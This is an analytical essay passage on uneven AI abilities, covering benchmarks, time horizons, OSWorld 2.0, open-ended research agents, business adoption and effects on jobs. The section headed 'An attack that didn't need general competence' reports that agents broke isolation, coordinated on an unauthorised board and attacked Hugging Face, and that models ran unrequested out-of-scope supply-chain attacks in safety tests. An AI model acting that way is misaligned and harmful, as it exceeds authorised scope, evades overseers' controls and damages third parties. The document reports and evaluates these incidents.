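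TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, mixed the two harnesses. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% doesn't have this flaw. A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability if the test prevents the model from using it.

Astra can play the games, but it costs far more than people do. Its 62.7% run cost about $26,000. Even if that run covered the whole benchmark, which was due to have a little over 150 games, it cost well over $100 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted. On Acemoglu's account, a machine that expensive would add nothing to productivity. The games are also much tidier than most work, since their rules never vary and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Its paper on the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), warns that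 developers' training data can come to target a benchmark, which makes high scores less informative.

Mathematics followed a similar course. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced FrontierMath, a set of original problems. The mathematician Terence Tao, who is not an AI sceptic, expected problems like these to remain beyond AI for at least several years. When Epoch added a harder group, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had corrected many faulty problems in between and cut the set to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but faulty problems could explain only part of such a large rise.

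### Measuring uneven abilities

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) popularized the word "jagged". Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, then the leading model, consultants who used it completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 40% higher. On another task, which the researchers chose because the model would get it wrong, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

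GPT-4 is long out of date, but the experiment revealed a problem with uneven abilities that the comparison with flight leaves out. Passengers know that an airliner can't perch, but the consultants couldn't tell where GPT-4's competence stopped, so a gap in its abilities made their own work worse.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They try to measure a system's whole profile by scoring ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total, with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which is close to Patel's complaint that models forget what they learn on the job.

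*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. This is the weak-link argument applied to a test score, and the same kind of formula describes it:

score = ((x₁^r + x₂^r + … + x₁₀^r) / 10)^(1/r)

Here x₁ to x₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities. When r is 1, the formula gives the plain average. When r is −1, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a zero for any ability makes the total zero. GPT-5's total is therefore 58% or 0%, depending on how far its other abilities can make up for its missing memory. Suppose its other nine scores were all equal and engineers raised its memory score from 0 to 10 out of 100. The plain average would rise from 58 to 59, while the total with r at −1 would rise from 0 to about 42.

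Nobody has measured r for a mind, and it probably varies by job. Running a department, for example, requires far more long-term memory than looking up a point of law. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition requires parity across the whole profile, so a system with uneven abilities fails it, whatever its effects.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures how much reliability falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first estimate, in December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes. The 80% horizon of the same model was only 27 minutes. METR fits a curve that we can write as

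chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's two horizons imply that k is about 0.58. If the curve held all the way down, Opus 4.5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven seconds. METR's tasks can't support an extrapolation that far, but the calculation does show how much a user's standards matter. By the 50% standard, Opus 4.5 could do half a day's work, and by Suleyman's standard for full automation it could do almost none.

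The appropriate standard depends on how hard it is to find and fix a failure. A programmer can test a piece of code and ask for another attempt, so a model that fails half the time may still save hours. Medical diagnosis needs a higher standard because a patient can't try out two diagnoses and keep the better one. Horizons at the lower standard have grown quickly. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said its tasks were too short to measure anything longer reliably.

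### Gaps that were open when last measured

Many office tasks on a computer take an hour or two. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, the first test of this kind of work, gave models everyday tasks in ordinary desktop software. The best model completed about 12% of them and people completed about 72%. The lab reported "significant deficiencies" in the models as computer assistants. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86% on a revised version of the test and the best agent had scored 90%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

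That gap has closed, but the median task took a person only about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test that the same lab built in response. The new test has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank account, and look up an employee detail in an old report. While it works, a new email changes the task. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask.

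In June, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks. The agents lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived midway through a task, guessed when they should have asked and skipped the final check. They seldom had trouble with clicking or coding. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

By late November, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard listed two scores for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort level, 44.3% and 31.4%. Steel.dev, a site that tracks such results, warns that the June and August releases of the test differ in tasks and grading, which may explain the gap. Either score is a large improvement since June, but both may already be out of date. A ranking that IT之家 published on 30 November includes newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, neither of which has a full-completion score on Snorkel AI's leaderboard.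 OpenAI calls the original GPT-6 Astra the world's best model for using a computer, but the score Steel.dev lists for it is OpenAI's own, covers a subset of the tasks and gives credit for partial completion.

Epoch AI explains that a task counts as complete only if it passes every checkpoint, of which there are about 27 per task. Opus 5 completed 44.3% of the tasks but earned 77.7% of the available credit, so it must have averaged about 60% on the tasks it didn't complete. A half-finished spreadsheet might still save its owner an afternoon, but an expense claim with the wrong amount is worse than none. Snorkel AI also reports that even the best agents complete almost nothing on the longest tasks.

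It also shows how uneven a single model can be. Astra solves 68% of the tasks in a test drawn from scientists' own workflows but only 16% in a test of building financial models in a spreadsheet, the reverse of what many people would have guessed.

Open-ended research is another gap. In most tests of AI research, agents try to improve a number that a computer can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to test the parts of research that a computer can't check. They found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not made public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and a budget for computing. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

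The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested sensible ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections human reviewers later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

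The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers is also a very small sample, though a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of them. Blind peer review would remove any such bias but add a lot of noise. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The experiment also came before Astra, so the gap may have narrowed since.

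These failures closely resemble the ones on OSWorld 2.0. In both cases, the agents carried out individual steps well but didn't notice, or didn't act on, signs that the work as a whole was going wrong. Human supervisors can notice these signs and act on them.

Physical work has no widely accepted test of this kind. The toddlers in Atkinson's example still need human carers, and LeCun is still right that no car can drive itself everywhere a person can. But a car doesn't have to drive everywhere to be useful. Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel in parts of several American cities, and the company says it provided over 14 million trips in 2025. Like the banks that printed account numbers in a typeface for machines, Waymo chooses conditions its machines can handle. Americans make a few hundred billion trips a year, however, so the effect on travel is still tiny.

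### What firms and workers report

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the official figures. An executive order has since required the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The new name seems to have deterred few firms from answering yes, since the share was 25.0% at the start of November.

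An earlier change of wording made far more difference. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of those with at least 250 employees said yes. It then asked about any business function, and the share rose to about 30% by February and about 41% by October. A Federal Reserve (2026) note cites a review of 16 surveys in which estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%. Comparisons over time are therefore meaningful only within a single survey that keeps the same wording. Firms have predicted their own use fairly accurately. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% expected to be using AI six months later, and the actual share has been slightly higher.

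But a firm that drafted one email with a chatbot counts as a user, so adoption figures don't measure benefits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Of those surveyed, 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. The 37% figure was unchanged from a year earlier, although the share of large firms using AI agents widely had risen from 27% to 40%. Only about 6% credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its impact significant.

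Weak links could explain why individual workers' gains don't raise company profits. If a lawyer drafts contracts in half the time but a partner takes as long as ever to approve them, the firm earns no more. Cost is another reason, since about a fifth of respondents said the expense of running AI had limited their use of it. But profit can understate a technology's value, because competition may pass most of the benefit to customers, as it does with airlines.

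Nearly a third of the survey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build its own with AI coding agents. Demirer and colleagues' count of releases misses most software that organisations build for themselves, so it may understate how much the software industry has changed.

Jobs have changed less than managers expected. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents thought AI would reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. About half that share reported a reduction a year later, though 39% now predict one. Small firms report even less change. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 people who had taken a Goldman Sachs training programme for business owners. Among those who used AI, 84% said it hadn't changed the size of their workforce, 6% had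 cut jobs and 5% had added them. These owners aren't typical, because they had chosen to take a business course, and their 86% rate of AI use also suggests this.

The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among young people. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement", which is consistent with this gap because a firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, and an average across all workers would hardly change. AI may not be the whole cause, since firms in exposed industries such as software also had other reasons to hire less. If it is the main cause, AI systems that can't replace experienced employees have still made it harder for young people to gain experience.

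### An attack that didn't need general competence

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks. At around this time, GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring 7.8% on the Standard version of ARC-AGI-3, so AI agents did serious harm before the gap measured by that test had closed.

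OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. By its own figures, Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra did worse than Sol in a different test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside its permitted scope through their software supply chain in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Nobody had asked either model to do this, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

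An attacker with a 29% success rate can keep trying, and ten independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. An accountant with the same success rate would be useless. Unreliability therefore protects against misuse much less than it limits useful work, which fits Jones's point that an attacker has to break only one link in a chain. However, the institute's result comes from a simulation, where no defender was likely to notice earlier attempts and respond.

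### Sorting the cases

The table sorts these abilities by whether AI had closed the gap by late November 2026 and how much it had changed the work that requires them.

| | Large effect on that work | Small effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| Gap closed | Conversation | Unfamiliar games; research-level mathematics problems |
| Gap open | Reliability without supervision (software, perhaps hacking) | Computer tasks of an hour or more; open-ended research; physical work |

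"Closed" means closed on a test, except for conversation. The line between large and small is a matter of judgment. Software counts as large because AI has changed how programmers spend their time and which products firms buy, even though output has risen much less than the amount of code.

Software is the strongest counterexample to the generality premise, the claim that a machine needs general competence before it can change a whole line of work. In July 2026 Acemoglu said, correctly, that machines lacked the reliability to automate whole jobs, but AI had already changed programming because programmers could check its work. This one case refutes the premise. A sceptic who relies on weak links can accept it and point out that checking now limits the gains.

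Conversation supports the repaired version of the argument. Someone who said in 2015 that the public wouldn't turn to AI for advice until it could hold a conversation would have been right. AI has since gained that ability, so the case also counts against treating a missing ability as permanent, as Hayes and Ford were inclined to do.

Closing some gaps has had only small effects, which is a problem for people who treat test scores as forecasts. Astra's results date only from September, so firms may not have had time to use its abilities. Solving unfamiliar games may also be like perching, an impressive ability whose absence never held planes back. Mathematics may take longest to judge, because even a great theorem can go decades without an application.

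A weak-link sceptic would expect AI to have small effects in long computer tasks, research and physical work, and so far it has. But any new technology has small effects at first, whether or not it lacks an important ability. Results on long computer tasks should soon help to distinguish these explanations. If agents come to complete nearly all of OSWorld 2.0 and the share of firms reporting higher profits still doesn't change, something other than missing abilities is holding the other firms back.

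AI has transformed how people write software, and it may be transforming computer security and the first years of some office careers. But these figures cover individual sectors, and none of them shows a change in the growth rate of a whole economy. One reason may be that software is a small part of the economy. It makes up about 2% of American GDP, so even a 30% rise in its output would add only about 0.6% to GDP. Spread over three years, that is 0.2 percentage points a year, about a fifth of what Coyle credits to broadband in the late 1990s.
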